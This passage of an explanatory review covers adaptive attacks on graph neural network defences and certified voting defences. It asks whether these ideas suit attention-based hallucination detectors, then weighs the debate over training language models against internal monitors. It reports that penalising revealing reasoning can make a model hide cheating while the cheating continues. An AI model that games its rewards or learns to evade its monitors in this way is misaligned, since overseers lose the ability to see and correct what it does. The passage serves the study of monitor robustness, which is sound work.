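together with the network's own classification loss. The first term keeps S close to A. The next two are the sum of the edge weights, which favours few edges, and the sum of the singular values, which favours low rank. In the last term, X holds the nodes' features and L is the normalised Laplacian of S, so the term is small when linked nodes have similar features. The method suits attacks that link dissimilar nodes in different communities, which were common at the time. Jin and colleagues reported that it clearly outperformed earlier defences.

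These results came mostly from attacks that were not designed for the defence being tested. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 49 defences, chose seven that covered the main types, and built a separate attack for each one with full knowledge of how it worked. Measured robustness was on average 40 per cent lower under these adaptive attacks than under attacks copied from an undefended network. Almost half of the defences did worse than an ordinary, undefended GCN.

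Low-rank filtering performed worst. Changing 2 per cent of the edges in a version of Cora brought the defended model's accuracy below 24 per cent. The attack chose edges that the filter would keep, often links to nodes with many neighbours. The researchers needed about three days to build a first working version. Pro-GNN took more experimentation to attack but also lost much of its advantage. A few defences kept part of their advantage in some settings, including one that combines neighbours' features using a robust median instead of an average.

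Later work supports this caution. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that their evolutionary attack did more damage than earlier attacks, even to networks trained on attacked graphs. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) re-evaluated seven attacks and eight defences on six datasets and found that the choice of target nodes and how the network was trained could completely change which methods appeared to work.

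Mujkanovic and colleagues also released their collection of about 2,700 altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences, and *GPromptShield* (2026) uses it. A defence that fails the test is weak, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to an attack designed for it. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that low-rank filtering would partly pass if the collection left out the graphs designed to defeat it.

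A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proof that no attack below a certain size can change a prediction. One approach divides a graph into many subgraphs, classifies each one and takes a vote. If each edge belongs to only one subgraph, changing an edge can change at most one vote. When 60 subgraphs vote for one class and 39 for another, ten changed edges cannot reverse the result. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) proves such a guarantee for altered training graphs. *AGNNCert* (2025) certifies some predictions against up to 200 changed edges when classifying nodes and up to 25 when classifying whole graphs. Using more subgraphs strengthens the guarantee but lowers accuracy.

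### Which of these ideas suit attention graphs

Graph defences are designed for cases where an outsider has changed a limited number of edges in an originally sound graph. A model in training produces its entire attention graph, and every update can change every edge weight. In a 200-token text, one head has 19,900 edges between different tokens, so a guarantee covering 200 changed edges offers no protection.

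Low-rank filtering could increase the risk. If every token attends only to the first one, the attention matrix has a single nonzero singular value, which comes entirely from the sink. A filter that keeps the largest singular values would therefore tend to keep the sink and remove finer differences between tokens. But if the sink has a short value vector, it is one of the parts of the attention matrix that training can change with the least effect on the answers.

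Pro-GNN, a structure-learning defense, relies on node features that the attacker has not altered, but training can change a language model's hidden states along with its attention. The closest equivalent to an unaltered graph is the frozen base model's attention to the same text, and a developer who has that can run the detector on it directly.

Voting may be more useful. A developer could fit separate detectors to different groups of heads and raise an alarm when enough of them flag a hallucination. A change confined to one group would affect only one vote, but a change in an early layer can alter attention in all the later ones, so the guarantee would not carry over. Ten detectors might still be harder to mislead through training than one that depends on a few dozen sink scores, though this is untested.

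The most transferable lesson is to test a detector against the kind of pressure it will face. For a language model, an adaptive test means training a small research copy against the detector while fact-checkers measure whether the copy's claims become more truthful. Using the detector in a loss term resembles an attack with full knowledge of it, while using it as an ordinary reward gives the model weaker guidance. If the detector still works after training with the loss term, the developer has good evidence for using it as a reward. A detector that fails this test might still work as a reward, as the original probe largely did in Fel and colleagues' experiments.

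### Should developers train on internal monitors at all?

Some writers think developers should never train a model against a detector. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the process that produced it or on the tools they use to examine that process. Developers use those tools to detect misbehaviour. Training on them teaches the model to defeat them, so developers can no longer see what the model is doing when they most need to.

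Mowshowitz was responding to a 2025 OpenAI paper about monitoring a model's written reasoning. According to Wong and colleagues' summary, penalising a model when its reasoning revealed cheating could make the reasoning less revealing without stopping the cheating. The same argument applies to any monitor whose score affects training, including one that reads attention matrices instead of written reasoning.

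OpenAI later published an investigation into cases where it had accidentally let graders see written reasoning during reinforcement learning. According to *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, the company found little change in a score for how easily others could monitor the reasoning. It repeated the training of one affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on this score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence against a large and easily measured loss, though a smaller loss could have escaped notice.

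In *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire argues for training on a model's internals. A probe needs little enough compute to grade outputs for training at scale. The usual alternative, a reward model, can learn many different rules from the same limited data, some of them wrong. Goodfire argues that a probe can learn fewer wrong rules because it is so simple. The paper presents internal features as a way to design a model's behaviour. The best evidence for training on internals is the paper's reduction in false claims, which an outside grader confirmed.

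Training only on outputs may not protect the monitors either. Wong and colleagues cite work by Drori and colleagues (2026) in which supervising only a model's output could still make its reasoning less revealing. If so, a strict ban would give up a useful signal without guaranteeing that the monitors stay reliable. Wong and colleagues also cite a 2026 argument by Neel Nanda, a co-author at Google DeepMind, that training against interpretability tools is an important research topic. Researchers can study the method while developers keep it out of widely used models for now. Wong and colleagues accept the use of probes in training, preferably with screening, but stress that monitoring cannot replace a well-designed reward.

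*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that developers should train on some indirect measures of good behaviour, such as monitors, and hold others back, because the measures they hold back determine how well they can later judge the model. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* adds that training against a detector is more useful when the detector is more robust.

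By that standard, attention-spectrum detectors are poor choices for a training signal. They raise many false alarms, their scores can depend on answer length, and some of their inputs can change with little effect on the answers. A developer who wants a reward based on the model's internal signals would do better to use a more accurate probe on a frozen model and keep the spectral detector out of training as a separate check. The developer would still need to test that detector against facts regularly, because training on one internal signal can disturb another.
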